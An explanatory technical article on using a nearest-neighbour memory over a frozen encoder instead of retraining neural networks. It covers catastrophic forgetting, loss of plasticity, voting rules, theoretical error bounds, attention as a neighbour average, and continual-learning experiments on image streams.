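# Nearest-neighbour memory as an alternative to retraining

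## Background: learning in weights and learning in a stored memory

A nearest-neighbour memory is a collection of labelled examples that a machine-learning system searches every time it makes a prediction. The system stores each example as a label and a list of numbers, which a trained neural network has computed from a picture, a recording or a passage of text. To classify a new item, the system computes the same kind of list for it, finds the closest lists in the collection and predicts from their labels. Engineers teach such a system by adding examples, without changing the network. They more often teach a neural network by training it further, which changes the numbers inside it, called weights, and can damage abilities it already had.

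### One new bird, two routes

iNaturalist, a website and app on which people post photographs of wildlife, runs a classifier that suggests a species for each picture. The list of species is never finished. Under the rule in iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* (2024), a species qualifies once users have posted at least 100 photos and 60 observations of it. Suppose a warbler has just passed that mark.

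One route is to train the network. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network influences another; a weight near the output might set how much a red breast counts towards the answer "robin". Training changes the weights by gradient updates. The training program measures the error on some examples as a number, the loss L, and moves all the weights θ a small step in the direction that lowers it:

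θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ), the gradient, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and η is the step size. If the network gives the correct name for a warbler photo a probability of only 10%, one update should raise that probability slightly. A full training run repeats this update a great many times and is slow. According to iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa*, the model underlying its releases from August 2022 took about four months to train on 27 million photos.

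iNaturalist found a shortcut. In iNaturalist's *New computer vision model* (2022), the developers describe freezing most of the weights and training only the very last layer, which picks the species. Accuracy stayed nearly the same in their tests, and they planned a full training run about once a year. The frozen part is an encoder, a trained network that turns an input into a feature vector (or simply a feature), the list of numbers that represents it. BirdNET, a network that recognises bird sounds, makes a concrete example. In *Transfer Learning with Semi-Supervised Dataset Annotation for Birdcall Classification* (2023), researchers took the values at its second-to-last layer, so that each 3-second clip became 320 numbers. A single trained linear layer on top of a frozen encoder is a linear probe, and iNaturalist's shortcut is close to that. It still involves training, and new species still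 arrive in batches. In May, iNaturalist (2026) announced an updated model with over 1,300 new taxa.

The other route skips training. The engineer runs the warbler photos through the frozen encoder and saves each feature vector with the label "warbler" as a record. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) applies this method to photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It notes that new species can be added to the database at any time, but that each prediction requires the extra step of searching the database.

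This works for a bird species that played no part in training the encoder if the encoder still places photos of that species close together. There is some evidence that encoders do. *Deep Metric Learning and Image Classification with Nearest Neighbour Gaussian Kernels* (2017) withheld some bird species from training and then plotted their features, which still formed clusters by species. A two-dimensional plot is only suggestive. *Perch 2.0* (2025), which describes a later bioacoustics model, used a numerical test that picks one recording, ranks the others by their distance from it, and scores how reliably recordings of the same species rank above the rest.

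### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continual learning means learning from data that arrives in sequence and changes over time, without forgetting what was learned earlier. For example, a classifier may have to learn new species every month and still name the old ones. Training it by gradient updates can go wrong in two different ways.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when training on new data overwrites the weights that held them. After a week of training on warblers alone, a bird classifier may start to misname sparrows it used to get right. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes two mechanisms. Gradient updates for the new task may raise the loss on old tasks. In the output layer, updates for the new classes also shift the boundaries between existing classes towards the new ones.

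Loss of plasticity, by contrast, affects future learning. The network becomes less able to learn new data quickly and well, so it never reaches the accuracy on the thousandth species that it easily reached on the tenth. Psychologists showed the effect in neural networks around 2000, before modern deep learning. Later papers contained hints of it, but none directly demonstrated it in continual learning, according to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of the work that made the subject prominent.

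*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested networks on a long series of small tasks, each made by pairing two of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network might learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks did not get harder over time. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, which has effectively no hidden layers, or worse.

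A second experiment makes it unlikely that this is just forgetting. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes from another image collection, CIFAR-100, then on ten, and so on up to 100. They kept all the old classes in the training data throughout, so the network never lost access to old material. At each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes for comparison. The continually trained network did better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

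A method can also reduce loss of plasticity without preventing forgetting. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing the activation function (the formula by which each unit computes its output) reduced the loss of plasticity in game-playing agents but did not cure the interference between old and new learning. Researchers therefore need to measure the two problems separately. In *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention*, Bekal, Pujari and Kelly (2025) run a "forward" test on upcoming data from the current task, where a decline over successive tasks indicates lost plasticity, and a "backward" test on samples from past tasks, where a decline indicates forgetting.

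Part of the mechanism is that units die. In a common type of network, a unit that outputs zero for every input also receives a gradient of zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, which used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. The weights had also grown larger, and more of the units had become redundant. These symptoms do not explain everything, because Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse while leaving all three measures about the same. Prakash, He and colleagues offer a more general account in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, in which the loss surface becomes flat in most directions at the start of a new task, leaving gradient descent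 little slope to follow.

In many cases, loss of plasticity should worry someone maintaining a classifier less than the headline result suggests. Dohare and colleagues found a remedy, continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random starting values during training. It removed the deficit entirely in the CIFAR-100 experiment. They also note that the loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, attribute much of the effect to abrupt changes of task. When they blended each task into the next, networks stayed plastic far longer. Gradual change does not always prevent the loss, though. Dohare and colleagues saw errors rise in a small problem where the inputs changed one bit at a time. There is less evidence for language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*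 (2026) reports that later tasks became only mildly harder to fit when researchers fine-tuned a model on one task after another, but they did not design the experiment to imitate long-term use.

Loss of plasticity is therefore a real failure of ordinary training, but it can be partly fixed. It is not enough reason by itself to stop training.

Both failures stem from an older problem, which the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980. A learning system must change to take in new things but stay the same to keep old ones. The Scholarpedia article *Adaptive resonance theory* gives the example of learning a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting the faces of one's family. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain that a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets, while one with too much stability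 cannot properly encode anything new. A frozen network is at the stable extreme. Adding a nearest-neighbour memory is an attempt to let the system learn by changing what the memory stores, while the network's weights stay fixed.

### What "non-parametric" means

Textbooks class nearest-neighbour prediction as non-parametric, meaning that the predictor grows with the data, not that the system has no parameters. BirdNET distinguishes 3,337 classes from 320 features, so its final layer needs about 1.07 million weights (320 × 3,337). Adding a species adds 320 weights, whether the engineer has ten recordings of it or ten thousand. A nearest-neighbour memory instead adds one record for each recording.

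Only the part after the encoder is non-parametric, while the encoder keeps all its parameters. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built image memories on several encoders. One of those they used most has about 300 million parameters, all learned in earlier training.

Bekal and colleagues observe that weighted nearest-neighbour prediction avoids both failures because it has no parameters to get stuck or be overwritten, a claim that recurs in the literature. This is true of the lookup rule, because adding a warbler record leaves every sparrow record intact. But the new record may now be the closest one to some sparrow photos, so the system may misname them. The frozen encoder may also give two new species nearly identical features, so the system may not be able to go on learning indefinitely. The claims that no record is lost, that no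 prediction gets worse and that the system goes on learning therefore each need their own evidence.

### Four things called memory

The word "memory" causes a good deal of confusion here, because researchers use it for at least four things.

In most work on continual learning, "memory" means a replay buffer, a store of past examples that the training program mixes with new ones when it updates the weights. Old sparrow photos in the buffer help the network relearn sparrows while it learns warblers. After training, the classifier makes its predictions without using these photos. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize the field for largely treating memory as such a buffer and neglecting its possible role at prediction time.

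A nearest-neighbour memory could hold the same sparrow photos as a replay buffer, encoded as features, but the system consults them for each prediction and doesn't change any weights. Deleting the sparrow records therefore affects predictions immediately, whereas emptying a replay buffer has no effect until the next training run.

Replay gives a network some training on old and new data together, which can improve its features. A nearest-neighbour memory that stores features from a frozen encoder omits this training. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets into four random chunks and trained a network on one chunk after another. They saved a copy of the network after each chunk and gave a linear probe the features from all the copies, so nothing the network had learned at any stage was lost. A single network that trained at each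 stage on all the data so far still did better. Their explanation is that some useful features emerge only when a network trains on old and new data together.

A language model's memory can also mean its context, the text it processes before producing its next word. A user can paste a description of the warbler into a conversation and ask questions about it straight away. Context is limited in size, and it is temporary, so the description won't be available in the next conversation unless another component saves it. Systems often combine context with long-term memory by searching the memory and copying what they find into the context.

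Finally, a network stores knowledge in its weights. What it has learned about robins is spread across a great many weights and mixed with what it has learned about everything else. Geirhos and colleagues compare training to carving knowledge into stone, since nobody can find the part about robins and edit it. Some recent systems add a second, smaller network as an external memory and keep training it, but Dorovatas and colleagues warn that this only moves catastrophic forgetting into the added network. Plain stored records avoid that problem but have their own forms of forgetting.

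### From exemplars to frozen encoders

The idea of predicting from stored examples is much older than deep learning. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that a classifier which copies the label of the nearest stored example makes, given unlimited examples, at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. In the 1970s psychologists developed exemplar theory, which holds that people recognise an object by comparing it with remembered examples, without needing an abstract rule. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) drew on both traditions. Its algorithms store examples one at a time without extracting general rules, so learning takes little computation and prediction takes comparatively more. The paper also lists known weaknesses, including errors caused by irrelevant attributes and a heavy dependence on the choice of similarity function. These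 weaknesses were serious for photographs, because two pictures of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. Deep encoders helped by producing features in which distance corresponds more closely to meaning. *Grafit* (2020) classified images by their nearest neighbours in such a feature space, and mentioned only in passing that new classes could be added at any time. Geirhos and colleagues made this possibility the focus of their work. They kept a pretrained encoder fixed, stored its features with their labels, and added 64 new classes to the memory without any training.

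## How a nearest-neighbour memory learns and predicts

### The loop

Geirhos and colleagues stored only the feature vectors and labels of their photos, not the images themselves. When a new photo arrives, a system with such a memory goes through six steps:

1. The encoder turns the photo into a feature vector, q.
2. A search finds the k stored records closest to q.
3. A voting rule gives each of these k records a weight.
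4. The system adds up the weights for each label and predicts the label with the highest total.
5. Someone supplies the true label.
6. The system inserts q and the true label as a new record.

The memory learns only when an example is inserted, and the next prediction can already use that example. *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* (Dasgupta and So, 2024) analyses the simplest version of this loop, in which k = 1 and the true label always arrives before the next photo. Real labels often take longer. In a wildlife app they depend on people who know the species, and the memory learns nothing from a photo that nobody identifies.

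"Closest" needs a definition. Geirhos and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

dist(q, z) = 1 − (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖)

The dot product q · z is the sum of each number in q times the matching number in z, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Vectors that point the same way have distance 0, and vectors at right angles have distance 1. If the system first scales every vector to length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so ranking neighbours by either measure gives the same order.

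For ImageNet, whose training set has about 1.28 million photos, Geirhos and colleagues compared q with every record. For larger memories they used an approximate search, which is faster but can miss some true neighbours.

### Counting the votes

The score of a label is the sum of the weights w of the retrieved records that carry it. Geirhos and colleagues compare four ways of setting the weight of the i-th closest record:

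- Plurality voting: w = 1
- Distance voting: w = exp(−dist)
- Softmax voting: w = exp(s/τ), divided by the sum of exp(s/τ) over all k records
- Rank voting: w = 1/(α + i)

Here s is the cosine similarity, 1 − dist. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weight drops as similarity falls. At the usual setting of 0.07, a record that is 0.1 less similar than another gets about a quarter of its weight. In rank voting, i is 1 for the closest record, and Geirhos and colleagues set α to 2. Their printed softmax formula uses distance instead of similarity, which, taken literally, would give the farthest records the most weight. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes the softmax rule correctly.

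Suppose k = 5 and the closest records are two warblers, with similarities to the query of 0.80 and 0.78, and three sparrows, with similarities of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 3 | B |
| Distance | 1.62 | 2.20 | B |
| Softmax (τ = 0.07) | 0.74 | 0.26 | A |
| Rank (α = 2) | 0.583 | 0.510 | A |

Under rank voting, A gets 1/3 + 1/4 and B gets 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7. Distance voting is close to plurality voting because its weights only range from 0.82 for the closest record to 0.73 for the fifth. Softmax voting depends on the gaps between the similarities. If the similarities were 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, softmax voting would switch to B, by 0.51 to 0.49, while rank voting would still give A because the order is the same.

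Now suppose the bird was actually a sparrow. The system inserts the photo as a B record, and someone uploads an almost identical picture. The five nearest labels are now B, A, A, B, B, because the farthest of the old sparrows has dropped out of the top five. B now wins the rank vote by 0.643 to 0.450, so a single insertion has corrected the mistake.

Surprisingly, using more neighbours can make predictions worse. With the DINOv2 ViT-L14 encoder, Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy under plurality voting fell from 83.2% at k = 10 to 81.4% at k = 100. Distance voting fell almost identically, and softmax voting fell from 83.5% to 82.9%. The researchers conclude that these rules give distant neighbours too much weight. The original five neighbours help to show why. If the bird in the example is really a warbler, plurality voting gets it right with one, two or three neighbours,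 ties with four and gets it wrong with five.

Rank voting can withstand more neighbours labelled B, but a sixth would change its prediction too. Its weights shrink with rank, which protects it at large k. Out of 100 neighbours, the first ten hold 43% of the total weight, compared with 10% under plurality voting. In the experiment, its accuracy peaked at 83.6% with 20 to 30 neighbours and was still 83.3% with 100.

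Softmax voting also reaches 83.6% at its best k, so the main advantage of rank voting is that it protects against a bad choice of k. With the weaker CLIP ViT-B16 encoder, softmax voting was slightly ahead at k = 10, by 73.3% to 73.0%, but at k = 100 it fell to 71.7% while rank voting reached 73.7%. This protection matters more in a live system than in a benchmark. *Growing to See* (2026), like many papers on image encoders, tries several values of k and reports the highest accuracy on the validation images. Someone running a growing memory has to choose k before knowing the correct labels, and a value that suits ten records per species may not suit ten thousand.

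### The price in accuracy

On a fixed task, a nearest-neighbour memory usually loses to a linear probe on the same features. Geirhos and colleagues give these ImageNet figures for DINOv2 ViT-L14, an encoder that learned from images without labels:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 81.1% |
| Rank voting | 83.6% |
| Linear probe | 86.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash reading 50 retrieved neighbours | 88.5% |

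Rank voting is 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the probe, which amounts to about 1,350 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. Unreliable records cause part of this gap. Geirhos and colleagues counted how often each record had supported a wrong answer on the training images and reduced its weight accordingly, which raised rank voting's accuracy to 84.1%.

Much of the rest comes from the vote itself. For the best encoder tested, the correct label appeared among the 100 nearest records almost 98% of the time, so the memory usually contains the answer, but counting labels is a crude way to pick it out. This is why Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, reached 88.5% when it received the query photo along with 50 neighbours and their labels. Without the neighbours it scored only 69.6%. I would not take this as evidence that nearest neighbours beat linear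 probes, however, because a like-for-like test would also let Gemini choose among the probe's leading guesses. Using Gemini also means running a large model on every photo.

The size of the gap also depends on the test pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the probe scored 71.3% and a memory of ImageNet photos scored 58.8%. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the memory scored higher, with 61.5% to the probe's 59.3%. Encoders also keep improving. *CanViT* (2026) reports 85.0% for a linear probe on a mid-sized version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, using larger input images. A probe's score alone doesn't show whether better features shrink the gap between probe and memory.

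### Linear probes and class means

A linear probe computes one score for each class c from the feature vector z:

score(c) = A_c · z + b_c

Training sets the weights A_c and the offset b_c by comparing the classes with one another. If only a few of the numbers in z separate warblers from sparrows, the probe can give those numbers large weights and nearly ignore the others. Cosine distance treats all the numbers equally, so irrelevant differences between two photos count as much as relevant ones. This probably explains much of the probe's advantage.

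The same joint training can make a probe forget when classes arrive one after another, even though the encoder does not change. *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Lesort, George and Rish, 2022) explains that training on the current classes makes their weights and offsets larger and those of past classes smaller.

The nearest class mean method lies between the probe and the full memory. The system averages all the feature vectors of a class into one vector μ_c and predicts the class whose mean is closest. It can update the mean as each new example arrives, by moving μ_c 1/n of the way towards the n-th example. Adding a class doesn't change the other means. For ImageNet, this method stores 1,000 vectors instead of the 1,281,167 in a full memory.

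Choosing the class with the closest mean is a form of linear classification in which the weights come from averaging. The squared distance ‖z − μ_c‖² equals ‖z‖² − 2 μ_c · z + ‖μ_c‖², and the first term is the same for every class. So the closest mean belongs to the class that scores highest in a linear layer with weights μ_c and offset −‖μ_c‖²/2.

Averaging can cause misclassification when a class has several distinct forms. Suppose each animal is described by a single number, with the males of one species near 1, its females near 5, and a second species near 2.5. The first species' mean is 3, where none of its members are. A male at 1 is 2 away from its own species' mean but only 1.5 away from the other's, so the system assigns it to the wrong species. A memory that stores every example classifies it correctly, because its nearest neighbours are the other males near 1.

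### The Cover–Hart bound

Cover and Hart's guarantee of at most twice the lowest possible error rate has a slightly tighter form. Let R* be that lowest rate and R the error rate of copying the single nearest label, with an unlimited number of records. For two classes,

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Suppose that, of all photos with a particular feature vector, 90% show warblers and 10% show sparrows. The best classifier always answers "warbler" and is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited records, the nearest one has practically the same feature vector as the query, so its label is another draw from the same 90/10 mix. The prediction is wrong when this label differs from the query's true label, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Averaging this over all feature vectors gives the bound.

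Using more neighbours can remove the extra errors. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, in *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification*, recount that the error rate approaches R* itself if k grows without limit while k/n, the share of the memory used in the vote, shrinks to zero. More votes average out label noise, and the shrinking share keeps the neighbours close to the query.

R* is the lowest error rate achievable from the encoder's features, so if the encoder gives two species the same vectors, R* is high and so is the bound. The proof also requires the records and the test photo to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *On the Finite Sample Performance of the Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Psaltis, Snapp and Venkatesh, 1994) explains. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proves the bound without Cover and Hart's further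 conditions on the distribution, but still requires this one.

### Streams that change

A changing stream breaks that requirement. "Fixed distribution" means the mix of species, their appearance and their correct names stay the same from the first record to the last query. "Independent" means one photo gives no hint about the next. When a new warbler appears, the memory has no records of it, so every prediction for its photos is wrong until someone inserts one. When one user uploads forty pictures of the same bird, the memory gains forty records but much less information than forty independent photos would provide. If taxonomists split a species in two, some old labels become wrong, however close their records are to the query.

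The Cover–Hart bound therefore does not apply to continual learning, which is the main reason for wanting such a memory. Nearest-neighbour prediction may still work there, but showing that it does requires a different argument.

Dasgupta and So give an example in which the system gets every prediction after the first wrong. The features are single numbers, with one label for negative numbers and another for the rest, and they arrive in the order −1/3, 1/9, −1/27, 1/81 and so on. Each new number is closest to the one just before it, which has the opposite sign, so the system copies the wrong label. However, according to *Online nearest neighbor classification* (2023), no learning algorithm can guarantee success on every possible sequence, even for a simple threshold like this one.

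A more encouraging result, which Dasgupta and So attribute to Kulkarni and Posner (1995), holds for examples that arrive in any order. It requires a minimum gap between the classes and, roughly speaking, a feature space of limited extent. One can then cover the space with finitely many regions, each narrower than the gap. Once the memory has a record in a region, it labels everything else there correctly, so it makes at most one mistake per region. Of these results, this one comes closest to describing a frozen encoder that is given new species in blocks. However, it assumes that the correct labels never change and that the encoder keeps all the species apart, which may not hold for lookalike species.

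Dasgupta and So's own theorem does not require the gap. The stream may depend on its past, as long as no step puts much probability on a very small region of the feature space. Under some further conditions on the geometry of that space, the share of mistakes then falls to zero. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because *Universal Online Learning* (2022) constructs a stream of numbers between 0 and 1 on which nearest-neighbour prediction ends up wrong almost all the time. The danger, as Dasgupta and So explain, is that a few untypical records can stay in the memory and become the nearest neighbours of many later queries.

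### How fast the error falls

"Unlimited records" is the other weak point of the Cover–Hart bound. The clearest results on finite memories concern regression, where the system predicts a number by averaging its neighbours' values. Suppose the true value changes smoothly, so that a small step in feature space changes it by at most a proportional amount. Then, with a good choice of k, the squared error shrinks with the number of records n roughly as

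n^(−2/(d+2))

where d is the dimension of the data. The rate comes from balancing two errors. Averaging k noisy values leaves a squared error of about 1/k. But the k nearest of n records spread out to a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), which adds a squared error of about (k/n)^(2/d). The two are equal when k is about n^(2/(d+2)), and substituting that into 1/k gives the rate.

If d is 2, halving the squared error takes four times as many records. If d is 10, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many, or 6,400 photos instead of 100. If the 320 numbers in a BirdNET feature vector all varied freely, halving the error would take about 3 × 10⁴⁸ times as many records, which would make the method unusable.

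Nearest-neighbour prediction can still work with long vectors because real data rarely fill the whole space. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that the d in the formula can be the intrinsic dimension around the query. Roughly, if doubling the radius of a small ball around the query multiplies the amount of data inside it by 2^d, the intrinsic dimension there is d. Photos whose features vary mainly with pose, lighting and plumage may have a low intrinsic dimension even if each vector contains hundreds of numbers. The system does not need to know that dimension in advance, because Kpotufe's procedure chooses k from the distances to the neighbours.

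Kpotufe also proved that no other method can achieve a better rate across all smooth functions of this kind. The rate is slow because smoothness is the only assumption. A linear probe makes the much stronger assumption that flat boundaries separate the classes, and it learns faster from the same examples when that is nearly true.

Classification can be easier than these figures suggest, because the system only has to identify the most likely label, not estimate its exact probability. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that nearest-neighbour classifiers disagree with the best possible classifier mainly on queries near the boundary between classes. For a single nearest neighbour and sufficiently smooth distributions, Psaltis and colleagues found that the gap between the error with n records in d dimensions and the error with unlimited data shrinks at a rate of about n^(−2/d). In 10 dimensions, halving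 that gap would take 32 times as many records. These rates also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, so they are at best a rough guide for a changing stream.

### Attention as a neighbour average

Attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer networks behind today's language models, uses nearly the same formula as softmax voting. It compares a query vector q with stored vectors called keys, z_i, each paired with a value, v_i. The output is a weighted average of the values:

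output = Σ a_i v_i, where a_i = exp(q · z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(q · z_j / τ)

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a neighbour average. If q and the keys all have length 1, then q · z_i = 1 − ½‖q − z_i‖². Substituting this into the formula turns each weight into exp(−‖q − z_i‖²/(2τ)) times a constant, which cancels when we divide by the sum. The weights therefore depend only on distance from the query, falling off along a bell curve.

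Attention reproduces the voting example if every warbler record has the value (1, 0) and every sparrow record has the value (0, 1). With τ = 0.07, attention over the five records outputs (0.74, 0.26), which matches the softmax scores in the table. Ordinary attention includes every stored pair. If it keeps only the k closest keys, it becomes weighted k-nearest-neighbour prediction, and if those k keys also get equal weights, it becomes a plain average of their values.

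*Test-time regression* (2025) derives the same weighted average by finding the single value that best fits the stored values when errors on nearby keys count for more. The paper also points out that attention keeps every key-value pair from the text it has processed, so its memory grows with the length of the text, much as a nearest-neighbour memory grows with each record.

The two methods also share a weakness. Santos and colleagues describe how small weights on many irrelevant keys can together outweigh those on the relevant ones, which resembles the loss of accuracy at large k. Adding a key also changes the shares of all the old ones. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this change is abrupt however small the new value is, because the key adds a new term to the sum in the denominator. In the example, a record of a third species as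 close to the query as the nearest warbler would cut the warblers' share from 0.74 to 0.52. The paper addresses this by giving each record an adjustable weight, so that a new one can be added gradually.

A nearest-neighbour memory and attention differ mainly in where their measure of similarity comes from. A nearest-neighbour memory applies a fixed distance to features from a frozen encoder. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains that attention learns its measure during training, using the correct answers. Attention can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant differences, much as a linear probe does. But a learned measure has weights, and further training can overwrite them. The method Bekal and colleagues propose carries this risk because, although it predicts from stored examples like a nearest-neighbour memory, it keeps updating the network that scores their similarity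 as new data arrive.

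## Plasticity: adapting to new data by adding records

### The argument and its conditions

Ordinary training can leave a network's weights in a state where further updates barely improve them. A nearest-neighbour memory has no weights to train beyond its encoder, so in principle it can keep learning as long as someone supplies labelled examples. The argument for this has three premises, each of which holds only under certain conditions: a new record affects the next prediction, one example is enough to learn from, and the memory contains no weights that could lose their ability to learn.

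Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, illustrate the immediate effect of adding a record with a repeated photo. If the system misclassifies a photo and then receives the correct label, it will classify the same photo correctly the next time. This is certain if k = 1 and the search finds the new record. With a larger k, older records can outvote it. Suppose k = 5, and the next photo is an exact copy of the memory's only record of a new warbler, but the other four nearest records are all sparrows. Plurality voting gives "sparrow" by four votes to one, and rank voting gives it by 0.76 to 0.33. If the sparrows have similarities of 0.70, softmax voting gives "warbler", because the matching record weighs about 73 times as much as each sparrow. But for a different photo of the warbler, with a similarity of 0.80 to the record and the sparrows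 still at 0.70, "warbler" wins by only 51% to 49%.

One example is enough if the encoder places other photos of the species closer to that example than to the records of other species, as good encoders often do. Geirhos and colleagues stored one photo for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and classified 59% of the validation photos correctly, where guessing would get 0.1%. Every class in that test had only one record, but a new warbler usually joins a memory in which similar species already have hundreds, and some of those may lie closer to the next photo of the new species than its own record does.

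The premise about weights is the most secure, since the lookup rule works the same way for the thousandth species as for the tenth. But a frozen encoder has no plasticity, so the memory can learn the thousandth species only if the encoder's existing features happen to distinguish it.

### Adding whole classes

Nakata, Ng and colleagues (2022) at Kioxia, a maker of memory chips, gave an early demonstration with deep features in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups and added one group at a time. Their encoder was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. For comparison, they trained five other systems from the same starting weights. The best of these was iCaRL, which replays stored photos.

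| Method | Choosing among all classes so far | Choosing among five classes, group known |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 43.9% | 80.9% |
| CLIP without stored examples | 56.6% | 84.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour memory on CLIP features | 67.9% | 90.8% |

In the middle row, CLIP classifies each photo by comparing it with the names of the classes, without seeing any examples. That alone beat iCaRL by 12.7 points on the harder test, and the stored records added another 11.3, so about half of the memory's lead came from what CLIP had learned before the experiment began.

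Geirhos and colleagues started with a memory of the whole ImageNet training set and added 64 classes from NINCO, a dataset designed to share no classes with ImageNet. The system then had to choose among all 1,064 classes. With rank voting, it classified 87.4% of the new-class photos correctly, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 83.6%. Across the voting rules, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 photos out of 50,000.

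This is good evidence that a memory can take in a batch of new classes without training, but weak evidence about long-term plasticity, because there was only one batch. The networks that Dohare and colleagues trained also learned well at first, and their decline became clear only over many tasks. In addition, the NINCO classes were probably easy to tell apart, since the system did better on them than on ImageNet.

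A second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues comes closer to the problem of the new warbler. They used a dataset of 10,000 animal and plant species from iNaturalist and treated one species at a time as newly discovered. The other 9,999 species had 50 records each, while the number for the new one rose from 0 to 50. With no records of the new species, the system could not name it, but it chose the right genus 35.2% of the time. Adding five to ten photos greatly improved its accuracy at the species level. More photos also improved accuracy at every higher level, such as family and order.

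iNaturalist's own classifier requires at least 100 photos of a species, so a memory might be able to suggest new species much earlier. The comparison is only rough, because the real collection is far less balanced than 50 photos per species.

The system in this experiment also used a more elaborate rule than a vote among neighbours. It worked down the taxonomic tree, choosing a group at each level from kingdom to species. For each candidate group, it measured the distances from the new photo to the group's records and the distances among those records. It then compared the two sets of distances with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how plausible it is that two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, and chose the group with the best match.

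Under this rule, a wrong choice near the top makes the correct species unreachable. The system also can't measure distances between records of a species that has only one. The experiment therefore provides evidence that the system can learn from a handful of photos, but little evidence about learning from one. A simple vote might need more or fewer photos.

### A stream of 39 million photos

Prabhu and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour memory on much longer streams. Their system, Adaptive Continual Memory (ACM), follows the usual loop: it predicts a label, receives the true one and inserts a record. Its encoder is a ResNet50, an image network trained on ImageNet. ACM also adjusts k as it runs. It retrieves 512 neighbours in order of distance, tries smaller values of k in powers of two, and keeps the value that would have worked best on earlier photos. This partly removes the need to choose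 k before the memory has grown.

The researchers used two streams, both in chronological order:

- CLOC contains 39 million photos from Flickr. The system has to work out where each was taken, choosing among 712 classes.
- CGLM contains 580,000 photos of 10,788 landmarks. Some landmarks have far more photos than others, and the mix changes quickly over time.

ACM's competitors included standard replay and four variants of gradient training. They all started from the same pretrained ResNet50 and could store and replay any earlier photo, but their computation was limited. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, had criticised tests that let a network finish training before the next data arrive. Prabhu and colleagues therefore allowed one gradient update for each batch of new photos, with 64 photos per batch on CGLM and 128 on CLOC. Each update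 also used an equal number of replayed photos, so a network trained on each photo about twice on average over the whole stream.

This budget hurt the trained networks more than any shortage of storage did. The networks' results were similar to those Ghunaim and colleagues obtained with a limit of only 40,000 stored photos.

Prabhu and colleagues measured adaptation by online accuracy, the share of correct predictions so far:

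a_t = (1/t) Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

Here ŷ_i is the prediction for the i-th photo, made before its true label y_i arrives, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. To measure retention, the researchers tested each system at the end of the stream on held-out photos from earlier periods.

ACM's online accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher than the best competitor's on CGLM and about 5 points higher on CLOC. Its retention was about 20 points higher on both.

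These leads don't show how much the lookup itself contributed, because the competitors not only used another kind of classifier but also updated the encoder and learned in batches. In a better-controlled comparison, Prabhu and colleagues gave six other classifiers the same frozen features, including the nearest class mean method, two linear classifiers and a random forest, and updated each one after every photo. ACM led in online accuracy by about 10 points on CGLM and 20 on CLOC, and in retention again by about 20 points on both.

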